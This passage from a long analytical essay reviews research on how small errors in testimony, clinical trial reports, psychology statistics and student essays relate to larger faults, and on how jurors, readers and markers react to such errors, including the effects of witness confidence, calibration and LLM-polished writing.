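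The witnesses in these experiments had no reason to lie, so the results don't settle whether inconsistency is a sign of lying. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, point out that a good liar may repeat the first story and so be more consistent than an honest witness. Dianiska and Meissner found the opposite. Their 99 participants went on a scavenger hunt around a university campus, and most then gave an interviewer a true account of some buildings and an invented account of others they had not visited. A week later, the true accounts were more consistent. But Dianiska and Meissner also describe work by Hudson and colleagues in which truth-tellers added more new details in a second interview than liars did. A judge who treats late additions as suspicious may therefore penalise honest people more than liars.

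### Discrepancies in clinical trials

The strongest evidence that small errors accompany serious faults comes from medicine. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) paired each of 50 retracted (formally withdrawn) reports with an unretracted report from the same journal. Three scientists read all 100 without knowing which had been retracted. They looked for statements that could not both be true, using no specialist knowledge. For example, one report gave 23 of 57 patients as 42%, when it is 40%, and another counted groups of five, five and six patients as 15 people.

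The scientists agreed on 479 discrepancies, 348 of them in the retracted reports. The median was four per retracted report and zero per unretracted report. At least one discrepancy appeared in 84% of retracted reports and 48% of unretracted ones, an odds ratio of 5.7.

That odds ratio overstates how damning a single discrepancy is, because it combines two likelihood ratios. Discrepancies appeared in 84% of retracted reports and 48% of the others, so retracted reports were 1.75 times as likely to contain one. They were also about 0.31 times as likely to contain none (16% against 52%), and dividing 1.75 by 0.31 gives the odds ratio of roughly 5.7. A reader who has found a discrepancy should use only the 1.75. For three or more discrepancies, the ratio rises to about 2.1, since 70% of retracted reports and 34% of unretracted ones had that many.

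Most trials are not retracted, so even a reader who finds several discrepancies should usually expect the report to stand. In *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*, Akst describes a statistical screen in which the anaesthetist John Carlisle found about 80 worrying papers among 5,087 trials, or 1.6%. Suppose a reader takes 1.6% as the starting probability that a trial has a fault serious enough for retraction. Finding one or more discrepancies would raise that probability to 2.7%, and finding three or more would raise it to 3.2%. A thorough search that found none would lower it to about 0.5%.

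These ratios may be too low, because some of the unretracted reports probably had serious undiscovered faults. They could be too high if journals retracted some reports because of the discrepancies themselves, but that doesn't seem to have happened often. Journals gave error as the reason for only nine of the 50 retractions, and readers' published criticisms rarely mentioned the discrepancies.

Misconduct was the reason for 23 of the retractions, and 19 of those 23 reports contained at least one discrepancy. It is evidently hard to invent data that agree with each other throughout a paper. All seven reports retracted for plagiarism also contained discrepancies. Seven is a small number, but copying someone else's text doesn't cause errors in the percentages, so these discrepancies look more like the general carelessness that a judge suspects when she notices a slip.

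Each of the three scientists spent a median of 23 minutes on a report and, on average, noticed fewer than half of the discrepancies on the final list. If a single reader finds no discrepancies in a report, that is therefore less reassuring than the 0.31 suggests.

Cole and colleagues advise against discounting a trial just because its discrepancies reach some threshold. They would rather ask for the raw data, since authors who made an innocent copying mistake can quickly show what happened. According to Retraction Watch's *Can you spot the signs of retraction?* (2015), their own paper had a diagram whose bars were in the opposite order to its legend. They apologised within hours, asked for a correction and pointed readers to the raw data, which they had already published.

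### Errors in reported statistics

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as three numbers: the test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so anyone can check for errors by recalculating the p-value. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. An error that moves a result across that threshold is much more serious than one in the fourth decimal place.

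Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, recalculated 1,148 results that 49 papers had reported as significant. They found 49 wrong p-values, and ten of those results, in seven papers, were not significant. Papers whose authors had not agreed to share their data for reanalysis contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 errors, and they included all seven papers with false claims of significance. After adjusting for the number of tests and the size of the p-values, they estimated that papers with shared data had 56% fewer errors.

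This result didn't hold up in larger samples, though it seems to confirm that slips are a sign of sloppy or defensive researchers. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis on 286 papers with 3,175 results, using statcheck, a program that finds and recalculates p-values. Papers with shared data had 17% fewer errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% fewer to 31% more. False claims of significance appeared in 14 of 178 papers without shared data (8%) and 7 of 108 with it (6%). *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, including Wicherts, 2017) had also found no overall relationship between data sharing and errors in three studies, the first of which covered 6,482 results.

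Data sharing is an indirect measure of quality, since researchers withhold data for many reasons. Wicherts and colleagues published error counts for each paper, which allow a more direct test of whether small errors go with large ones. Of the 21 papers with at least one wrong p-value that didn't affect significance, five also had a false claim of significance. Of the other 28 papers, two did. Papers with a false claim of significance were thus 1.9 times as likely as the rest to contain a smaller error, a likelihood ratio close to the one for retracted trials. But only seven papers had a false claim of significance, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

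Small errors are also too common in psychology to say much about any one paper. Nuijten and colleagues cite estimates that about half of psychology papers using these tests contain at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contains an error that changes significance. Suppose some papers have a hidden fault of another kind. By Bayes' rule,

P(fault | inconsistency) = P(fault) × P(inconsistency | fault) / P(inconsistency).

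About half of these papers contain an inconsistent p-value, so finding one can at most double the probability of the fault, and would do so only if every faulty paper contained one. In a field where one paper in 20 had such errors, finding one could multiply that probability by up to 20.

In 47 of the 49 errors that Wicherts and colleagues found, the reported p-value was too small, which made the evidence look stronger. Random copying mistakes should go in both directions. Some of the imbalance arises because the study included only results reported as significant, which excluded significant results misreported as non-significant. But authors may also recheck disappointing numbers more carefully than welcome ones.

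### Does polished writing still indicate quality?

Readers also judge research by its writing. People who write carefully may handle data carefully too, in which case clumsy prose is mild evidence against a paper. Large language models (LLMs) have changed this by making polished prose almost effortless.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used the wording of the abstracts to estimate which papers had help from an LLM. They then checked how the complexity of the writing, based on sentence and word length, related to whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted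 papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of the preprint collections they studied, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. They conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. But reviewers may mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot, and researchers with less to report may rely on LLMs more. The detection method probably missed authors who edited the LLM's text heavily, and the papers were written before much better models came out. Complex writing also isn't the same as error-free writing.

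*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) concludes from an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles that LLM help with writing is not simply a marker of lower quality, and argues against treating it as a fault in itself. Authors who write in a second language have an obvious reason to use it, and the mistakes they made in English without it were never good evidence about their data.

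Suppose that, without LLMs, 10% of careful researchers and 50% of careless ones leave a noticeable mistake in their prose. Careful researchers are then 1.8 times as likely as careless ones to write clean prose (90% versus 50%). Now suppose 80% of each group use an LLM that removes every such mistake. Only 2% of careful researchers and 10% of careless ones still leave one. Clean prose is now almost no evidence of carefulness, because careful researchers are only 1.09 times as likely to produce it (98% versus 90%). A mistake is rarer but is still as strong evidence of carelessness as before, because careless researchers remain five times as likely to leave one.

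This depends on careful and careless researchers using LLMs equally. If careful researchers preferred to write without them, a typo could even become a sign of care.

LLMs also introduce errors, such as citations to papers that don't exist. An invented citation may be a minor error in that the argument survives without it, but it suggests that the author never opened the source. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the team behind the preprint study examined only citations it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately.

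### Which small errors carry information

Errors that predicted larger faults tended to come from the same work as those faults. A witness who contradicts an earlier statement may be guessing, and someone who guesses about the jacket may also guess about the face. A trial report whose patient numbers don't add up comes from people who mishandled or made up the data behind the main result. The errors that didn't predict larger faults had separate causes, such as a new question in the second interview or an author's limited English. A wrong total in the engineer's table of loads should therefore matter more to the juror than a wrong weekday, even if neither affects the conclusion.

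Even an informative error was weak evidence on its own. The likelihood ratios for trials and psychology papers were all close to two, about the same as for the engineer's wrong weekday.

Researchers have much less data on errors that competent people hardly ever make, like the engineer's remark about the newton. The closest example is what Cole and colleagues call a missed p-value, where a report treats two groups of patients as similar although its own figures show a significant difference. This error occurred in some of the retracted trials and in none of the 50 unretracted ones. But if the groups differed before treatment began, the treatment may not explain the result, so this error often matters to the trial's conclusion.

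## How strongly do jurors and readers react to one small error?

If unreliable witnesses make an error twice as often as reliable ones, the error should lower a witness's credibility only a little. Psychologists study how people actually react by running mock trials, in which volunteers watch or read a case and judge it as jurors would. In some of these experiments, a few small errors destroy the witness's credibility, while in others people hardly seem to mind them.

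### A single proven error

Lavis and Brewer (2017), in *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony*, tested the situation closest to that of the juror who hears the engineer name the wrong weekday. In two experiments, people judged a witness who had been proven wrong about one detail. Sometimes the detail helped to prove the case, and sometimes it didn't. The error made people doubt the witness's other details and the account as a whole. There was weaker evidence that people doubted the other details more when the wrong one mattered less to the case.

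An error about a central detail should count more against a witness than an error about the background. People usually remember the main events better, and *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* cites an experiment with a filmed event in which accuracy varied with how central a detail was. Suppose that good witnesses get 5% of central details and 25% of background details wrong, while poor witnesses get 20% and 50% wrong. Poor witnesses are then four times as likely as good ones to get a central detail wrong, but only twice as likely to get a background detail wrong. A juror who was 80% sure that the witness was a good one should drop to 50% after an error about a central detail, but only to 67% after an error about the background.

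The pattern could still make sense for details that good witnesses hardly ever get wrong, like the engineer's remark about the newton. Another such detail would be the floor a bank teller works on, even if it has no bearing on the robbery she saw.

A less flattering explanation is that people hold a trivial error against the witness because it doesn't affect anything else. A juror who learns that the witness was wrong about the getaway car can treat the error as a weakness in the prosecution's case rather than a reason to doubt the witness. An error about the weather doesn't weaken the case, so the juror can only revise their opinion of the witness. Treating the two errors this way would be a mistake, because the error about the car should count against both the case and the witness.

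Lavis and Brewer also looked at what people concluded about the witness. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. The error made the witness seem dishonest or forgetful, and these impressions affected the witness's credibility.

It is more reasonable to infer forgetfulness than dishonesty from a trivial error, since a liar gains nothing by making one. Forgetfulness can cause an error about anything, and a witness who has forgotten one detail may have forgotten others, though the link is weak in practice. However, mediation analysis can't easily show which impression came first, because people who have already lost faith in a witness may rate the witness's honesty and memory lower for that reason.

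### Contradictions under cross-examination

In *Effects of inconsistencies in eyewitness testimony on mock-juror decisionmaking*, Berman (1995) showed 300 people a 35-minute video of a bank robbery trial. Berman and Cutler (1996) later published the experiment as a journal article. The main evidence in the trial was the testimony of a teller who identified the defendant. Berman edited one master tape into four versions that differed only in the teller's answers to four questions: whether the robber seemed nervous, whether he threatened her, where he put the money and whether he wore a gold chain.

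In one version the teller was consistent. In the others she gave details she had never mentioned to investigators, contradicted what she had told them, or contradicted what she had said earlier in the trial. When the defence lawyer confronted her with each discrepancy, she stood by her latest answer.

| The teller's testimony | Voted to convict | Effectiveness of the teller (0 to 6) | Culpability of the defendant (0 to 6) |
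|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 69% | 4.34 | 3.83 |
| New details at the trial | 37% | 3.55 | 3.22 |
| Contradicted her earlier statements | 20% | 2.91 | 2.58 |
| Contradicted herself in court | 20% | 2.71 | 2.56 |

These are large drops, but the verdicts make them look larger than they are. A juror votes to convict only if belief in the defendant's guilt passes a threshold, so a modest fall in belief can change many votes. The culpability score, which combines the estimated probability of guilt with the strength of each side's case, fell by about a fifth of the scale after contradictions. The teller was also inconsistent four times rather than once. Berman warns that a short trial may exaggerate the effect because the eyewitness takes up so much of it.

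Even so, a drop of this size is hard to justify. Berman cites Fisher and Cutler's analysis of 612 attempts to pick someone out from photographs, in which witnesses' consistency had an average correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of their choices. The reaction to new details is even harder to defend. The conviction rate nearly halved, although Krix and colleagues found that new details are almost as accurate as those a witness repeats.

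Berman had expected the teller to do worst when she contradicted herself in court. An honest witness can forget or misremember between an interview and a trial, but has less excuse for changing her story within one cross-examination. The jurors did not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of inconsistency. The 100 members of the public in the experiment reacted in much the same way as the students, so the use of students doesn't explain the result.

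Jurors who become sceptical because a witness misremembered a gold chain will doubt accurate witnesses almost as often as mistaken ones. Their scepticism might still bring them closer to the truth on average if people trust eyewitnesses too much to begin with. Participants in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* believed false identifications 37% of the time. But the added scepticism would protect some innocent defendants while letting some guilty ones go free, and a general warning about eyewitnesses could do the same without singling out those who made a minor error.

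In a related experiment, reported in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) varied whether a witness was inconsistent about central or peripheral details. Both kinds of inconsistency made the witness seem less credible and the defendant less culpable, and inconsistency about central details also led to fewer convictions. These results give little support to the idea that trivial errors do the most harm. They are closer to what one would expect from jurors who count a central error against both the case and the witness. However, this experiment tested inconsistencies, whereas Lavis and Brewer tested a detail that was proven wrong.

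### Errors that jurors let pass

Not every experiment finds a reaction. Berman describes one by Lindsay and others in which a witness told police that the criminal was blond, then identified a dark-haired defendant and said she was certain. The contradiction concerned the identification itself, but it didn't affect the verdicts. In another, by Leippe and Romanczyk, inconsistencies made a child witness less credible but not an adult one, and they didn't significantly change the verdicts for either. *Understanding the effect of witness demeanour and testimonial inconsistencies on juror judgements* (2018), a student thesis from Adelaide with 127 participants, likewise found that inconsistencies had no significant effect on the estimated probability of guilt, although the witness's demeanour did.

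Some errors may have no effect because there are too few of them. In *Would you believe an intoxicated witness?*, Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2022) showed 281 people a video of a scuffle outside a pub, then a written statement by a woman who appeared in it, with no errors, two errors or four. Two errors made no detectable difference to her credibility, which averaged 2.02 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.07 for a statement without errors. Four errors lowered it to 1.64. Seeing her drink wine instead of orange juice lowered her credibility almost as much as the four errors did.

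One of the two errors was about the attacker's clothes, but the other was the claim that he had kicked the victim as well as pushed him, which could matter a good deal in an assault case. Participants may not have noticed the errors, since nobody pointed them out and they had only their own memory of the video to compare the statement with. In Berman's trial, by contrast, the defence lawyer made sure that the jurors noticed all four discrepancies.

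That can't be the whole explanation, since Leippe and Romanczyk also highlighted some of the contradictions in their written summary of a trial. But it would help explain how people can be tolerant of errors in everyday life and severe in court. Readers on their own miss many errors, so they never have to decide how much those errors matter. An opponent who points one out makes people notice it and suggests that it matters.

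### Why trivial detail is persuasive

An unchecked trivial detail usually helps the person who gives it. Berman lists 1989 work by Bell and Loftus among the mock-trial studies in which people judged accuracy by signs that are doubtful at best, such as how much detail a witness gives and whether minor details are right.

In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) had 283 students read about a convenience store robbery and a trial in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. Depending on the version, each witness gave details typical of such a shop, unusual details or no details. When only one witness gave details, the students rated that witness more highly, whether the details were typical or unusual.

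It makes some sense to trust detailed testimony more, because a person who was paying attention can usually say more. But detail is also easy to invent, and each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose two witnesses are equally reliable and get 5% of their details wrong. The one who gives two details has a 10% chance of making at least one error, and the one who gives 20 has a 64% chance. If nobody checks, jurors will credit the second witness with a vivid memory. But if a lawyer checks every detail and jurors react to the mere presence of an error, the second witness will usually seem less credible than the first.

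### Why an error hurts a confident witness more

Confidence also helps a witness until someone finds an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments on this effect. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students in the first experiment read a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half of the transcripts, the witness also said the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

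Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither had made the error, but less credible when both had. The uncertain witness who had made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as the confident witness who had not.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident and then learned that both witnesses had misremembered what they were doing earlier that day. Neither account of the accident depended on that detail. The witness who had been sure of the wrong detail lost more credibility than the one who had been unsure, and was no longer seen as more credible.

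A judge has a good reason to react this way. Suppose that when reliable witnesses say they are certain, they are wrong 2% of the time, while unreliable witnesses are wrong 20% of the time. A confident error then lowers the odds that a witness is reliable by a factor of ten. When witnesses say they are unsure, the reliable ones might be wrong 30% of the time and the unreliable ones 40%, so an error lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.3. A judge who starts out 80% sure that the witness is reliable should drop to 29% after the confident error but only to 75% after the hedged one.

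A confident error also makes it harder to judge the witness's other claims. Both witnesses to the accident were sure about who caused it, and a juror has little to go on except that certainty. One witness had been just as sure about the earlier part of the day and was wrong, so their certainty about the accident is weaker evidence. The other witness had said they were unsure of the detail they got wrong, so the juror can rely on their certainty about the accident as much as before.

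Psychologists call a speaker well calibrated when the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Tenney, in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, proposes that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence to the contrary. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six considered a speaker's accuracy and confidence, but only the adults considered calibration.

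MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that calibration explains whom people believe, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone does. To test whether people simply like modest witnesses, they included a less confident witness who was badly calibrated. According to Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, this witness was wrong about the detail they had been sure of and right about the one they had doubted.

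Calibration may not explain every case in which confidence backfires. Lebensfeld had earlier found that when people learn a witness saw a crime in poor conditions, such as bad light or at a distance, they lose more faith in a highly confident witness than in a moderately confident one. The thesis tested whether this happens because the highly confident witness seems badly calibrated. The results didn't support that explanation, possibly because the attempt to change how well calibrated the witnesses seemed had failed.

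### Being wrong for a good reason

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated part of the work on car accidents in an online study, with a variation. Two witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger. One was confident about everything, and the other was confident about everything except the passenger.

In the first experiment, 108 participants learned that both witnesses had named the wrong man, and then that the real passenger was probably that man's identical twin, who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, another 109 learned that both witnesses had named the right man, and then that neither could have seen his face. After each step, participants rated the witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6.

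| What participants knew | Confident witness | Cautious witness |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: only the testimony | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| He had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Second experiment: only the testimony | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could see his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The error lowered the confident witness's rating by 1.7 points. The cautious witness's rating rose slightly, perhaps because participants had also learned that both witnesses were right about the weather.

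Learning that the error came from confusing identical twins restored most of the confident witness's credibility. In the 2008 experiment that Pozzi and Mazzarella were repeating, the same excuse had restored all of it. Almost anyone would confuse identical twins, so reliable witnesses would make this error about as often as unreliable ones, which puts the likelihood ratio close to one. A judge who ignored the twin would wrongly count the error against the witness.

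The participants rated the confident witness who was right by luck lower (3.43) than the confident one who was wrong for a good reason (4.07). They cared more about whether the witness had grounds for confidence than about whether the witness was right. That is sensible if they want to know whether to believe the witness's other claims, because a lucky guess gives no reason to expect the next one to be right.

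The experiments can show that people react to the right things, but not that 1.7 points was the right amount, because nobody knows how much less accurate such a witness would be about the accident. People may also have a motive other than accuracy. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that a confident speaker accepts in advance a penalty if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. On this view, part of the lost credibility is a penalty that keeps confident speakers honest. Such a penalty makes sense among colleagues who will rely on each other again, but a juror who wants to know what happened in one accident should lower their confidence in the witness only as far as the evidence requires.

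### When to admit doubt

Pozzi and Mazzarella's ratings give a rough idea of when an arguer who is unsure of a detail should admit it before anyone checks. The confident witness ended up rated 0.69 points higher than the cautious one if the identification was right and 1.43 points lower if it was wrong. So if someone is certain to check the detail, the witness should admit to being unsure when the chance of error is above about a third, since 0.69/(0.69 + 1.43) = 0.33.

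Most details are never checked, and when no check was made, a confident witness was rated on average about half a point more credible than a less confident one. If only half of all details are checked, sounding sure raises a witness's expected credibility until the chance of error reaches about 56%. A witness who cared only about credibility would then claim to be certain of some details that were more likely false than true. These figures come from one pair of fictional witnesses and assume that a point of credibility is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Still, they suggest that the severe reaction to a confident error discourages bluffing only if errors are reasonably likely to be discovered.

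Bluffing is even safer when the arguer shows confidence without stating it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had people choose between a confident and a cautious potential collaborator or adviser, then revealed how well each had performed. Confident candidates who had performed badly fell behind the cautious one if they had stated their confidence in words, but stayed ahead if they had shown it only through things like posture and tone of voice.

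Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to being 70% or 95% sure, so nobody can show that the speaker's confidence was misplaced. Nonverbal confidence also backfired when it was clearly tied to a claim people could check. A judge who penalises only explicit statements of certainty will therefore be harder on an arguer who says exactly how sure they are than on one who sounds authoritative.

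Tenney and colleagues describe a similar reaction to job applicants. In an earlier experiment, applicants who had exaggerated a crucial skill were at first more popular than modest ones. Once the exaggeration came out, people passed them over, although they were as skilled as the others. An employer would understandably hold the error against them because it was about their own ability. But an employer who already knew how skilled they were had less reason to care about the exaggeration, unless the job also required honest reporting.

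Once someone has found the error, the arguer can no longer hedge the claim, only explain the mistake. The twin worked as an excuse because it put the blame on the circumstances. An arguer who says "I got mixed up" puts the blame on their own memory, which the judge is relying on for everything else. This can hurt credibility more than lying. In the first of three studies (1,196 participants in total) reported in *The Curious Case of Courtroom Liars' Credibility* (Lassetter, Tenney and colleagues, 2021), people judged courtroom witnesses who had lied to be more credible than witnesses who had unintentionally mixed up information. The later studies suggest that the effect depends on the setting. People may have trusted the liars more because a liar knows what happened and might tell the truth under oath, while a confused witness can't, however hard they try.

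## Are experts better than novices at setting irrelevant errors aside?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of what the witness was describing. A judge who knows the subject can infer more from an error, but may also notice more errors and be more bothered by them. Much of the evidence on this comes from teachers marking essays, because researchers can add mistakes to an essay without changing its argument.

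### The novice's problem

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose one engineer tells a jury that the crane collapsed because of a faulty weld, and another blames the operator. A juror who knows nothing about welds can't test either claim against their own opinion. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't assess its truth, and exoteric if the novice can.

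A novice can usually spot a slip by looking up a weekday or the date of a study, but often needs expert knowledge to tell whether the error matters. That would be the case if the additive's recipe had changed between the date given and the correct one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes assessing the disputed issue oneself from assessing how reliable the experts are. When the official catches a wrong date, she learns something about Model A, not about the disputed issue, though checking a claim and finding it false can feel like assessing the issue.

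### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to compare experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A minor error affects some of these more than others.

A novice can learn from the experts' arguments without being able to assess them. Goldman takes it as a sign of greater expertise if one expert rebuts everything the other offers as evidence and the other never manages a rebuttal. Correcting a date doesn't rebut any evidence, so it shouldn't count. But a novice who can't judge whether a rebuttal is correct may also be unable to tell whether it is a rebuttal at all. If Model B corrects the date and Model A concedes, the official may wrongly take this as a sign that Model B has more expertise.

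One expert's slip is no reason to doubt other experts who reached the same conclusion separately, but a slip that several experts share suggests that some of them copied from others. Suppose 2% of the experts who look up a study for themselves misdate it to 2019. Two experts who each looked it up would both make that error about once in 2,500 cases, but an expert and a colleague who copies from that expert would both make it once in 50. The shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 50. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would be just as likely to follow the first when the first was wrong as when the first was right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general. Even so, a shared mistake is a good reason to ask where each expert got the conclusion.

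Credentials summarise many earlier checks by people able to assess the specialist parts of an expert's work, so getting one weekday wrong should count for little against those credentials. A slip is evidence of bias only if it favours the expert's side. Even then, a juror may learn more by asking who is paying the expert. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug company funding. The gap is large, although some of it may arise because companies choose to study more promising drugs.

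Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because novices can eventually check some claims that only experts could judge at first. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Anyone could have looked up the weekday of an inspection, so an engineer's mistake about it is better evidence of how careful they are than of how well they know engineering. But jurors can't look up witnesses' track records, so that mistake may be the only part of the engineer's record they have.

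### What an expert can tell from an error

A corrosion chemist would know whether the additive's recipe had changed, and therefore whether Model A's wrong date mattered to its argument. The chemist would also know how often competent people make that mistake. If a popular handbook reprinted the study in 2019, perhaps 30% of competent chemists and 35% of other chemists would give 2019 as the study's date, so the error would be very weak evidence that Model A is incompetent.

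This knowledge can also mislead the chemist. Suppose chemists in this field always give chloride as a percentage of the cement's weight, but Model A gives it per cubic metre of concrete. The sum is correct either way, and the official wouldn't notice the difference. But to the chemist, it looks like something no trained person would write.

If a colleague had written it, the chemist might be right to react strongly. If 1% of careful chemists and 10% of careless ones break the custom, a breach should lower the chemist's trust that a colleague is careful from 80% to 29%. But an arguer from another field, or one writing for a port official, has little reason to follow the custom. If 60% of careful outsiders and 65% of careless ones break it, the same 80% trust should fall only to 79%. An expert who judges outsiders by the standards of colleagues will therefore overreact badly, because of knowledge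 that the novice doesn't have.

Similarly, teachers who mark essays know the conventions of written English well, and a misspelling breaks those conventions without weakening the essay's argument.

### Polished essays and misspelt ones

In the 1960s, Scannell and Marshall asked markers to judge a history essay on its content alone, but the markers still gave lower marks to versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words. In another experiment, however, 480 classroom teachers graded versions of one essay with between zero and 18 spelling errors, and their marks did not differ significantly between versions.

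Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested whether a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, helps markers judge content rather than surface features. They wrote two essays on economic globalisation. One was fluent but didn't properly answer the question. The other answered every part of it, but they added 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. One group of education students, mostly new teachers, and one group of business students marked each essay out of 100, first without the rubric and then with it.

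| Markers | Fluent essay that missed the question | Correct essay with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students, rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students, rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 |

The education students, who should have known more about marking, preferred the fluent essay, even though it missed the question. With the rubric, the fluent essay gained on the correct one by about three points among the education students and four and a half among the business students. Some of this gain was legitimate, because the rubric gave ten points for spelling, grammar and other mechanics. But markers also gave the fluent essay, which had no citations, an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for citations.

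Several markers said they gave the correct essay a low mark because the writer hadn't taken the time, or perhaps hadn't cared enough, to check the spelling. They were inferring the writer's character from a slip, as jurors do with witnesses.

The experiment can't show how much harm the 20 errors did, because nobody marked a version of the correct essay without them. The markers also had no training with the rubric. *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021) cites a follow-up by Lovorn and Rezaei among studies in which drawing markers' attention to the criteria made their marks more consistent or accurate.

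Rezaei and Lovorn's paper reports 326 participants, but its four groups add up to 336, which looks like a typing mistake. A less obvious discrepancy matters more. The scores for separate criteria, including citations, come from 287 ratings of the fluent essay, although only 156 people in the four groups marked it. The 131 unexplained ratings raise that essay's average score when marked with the rubric from about 63 to 68, and its lead over the correct essay from four points to more than nine.

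### Do warnings help?

Jansen and colleagues took four argumentative essays, two strong and two weak, by secondary-school pupils writing in English as a second language. They made two versions of each essay that differed only in spelling and punctuation. One had about one error per 100 words (roughly five in the whole essay) and the other had about seven (roughly 32). Fifty-one trainee teachers each marked all four essays, two with few errors and two with many.

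The trainees rated how well each essay supported its arguments on a scale from 1 to 4. Essays with few spelling errors averaged 2.84 and essays with many averaged 2.64, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This is a halo effect, in which a judgment of one quality affects the judgment of another. But strong essays scored 0.78 points higher than weak ones, so the quality of the support affected the ratings about four times as much as the spelling did. The halo effect was larger for ratings of grammar and vocabulary, perhaps because a misspelling can look like a wrong ending or a wrong word.

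In a second experiment with 66 trainees, 30 first read a warning that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read only a request to be balanced and fair. The table shows how many points an essay lost on each scale when it had many spelling errors instead of few.

| Scale (1 to 4) | First experiment, no warning | Second experiment, no warning | Second experiment, warning |
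|---|---|---|---|
| Support for arguments | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Grammar | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Overall task completion | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The warning nearly removed the halo effect on scores for support of arguments, the scale closest to what a judge of arguments has to assess. There is weaker evidence that it helped with vocabulary and task completion, and it made no significant difference on the other three scales. The warned trainees still marked down the spelling itself and distinguished strong essays from weak ones about as well as the others did, so the warning didn't simply make them lenient.

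The warning may have helped less than this suggests. The warned trainees had about the same average halo as the trainees in the first experiment, who had no warning. The warning looks effective because the unwarned trainees in the second experiment had an unusually large halo. Jansen and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so the unwarned trainees are the right comparison, but the groups were small enough that the difference could partly be luck.

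Two column headings appear to be swapped in the paper's table of averages for the second experiment, and the figures given here correct this. The same ratings go into the comparison of few errors with many and the comparison of strong essays with weak ones, so both pairs of figures must have the same average, which they do only if the headings are switched. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the paper's statistical tests match the corrected table. A reader who understands the design can work this out in a few minutes, while other readers can see only that the table and the tests don't match.

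### Does experience help?

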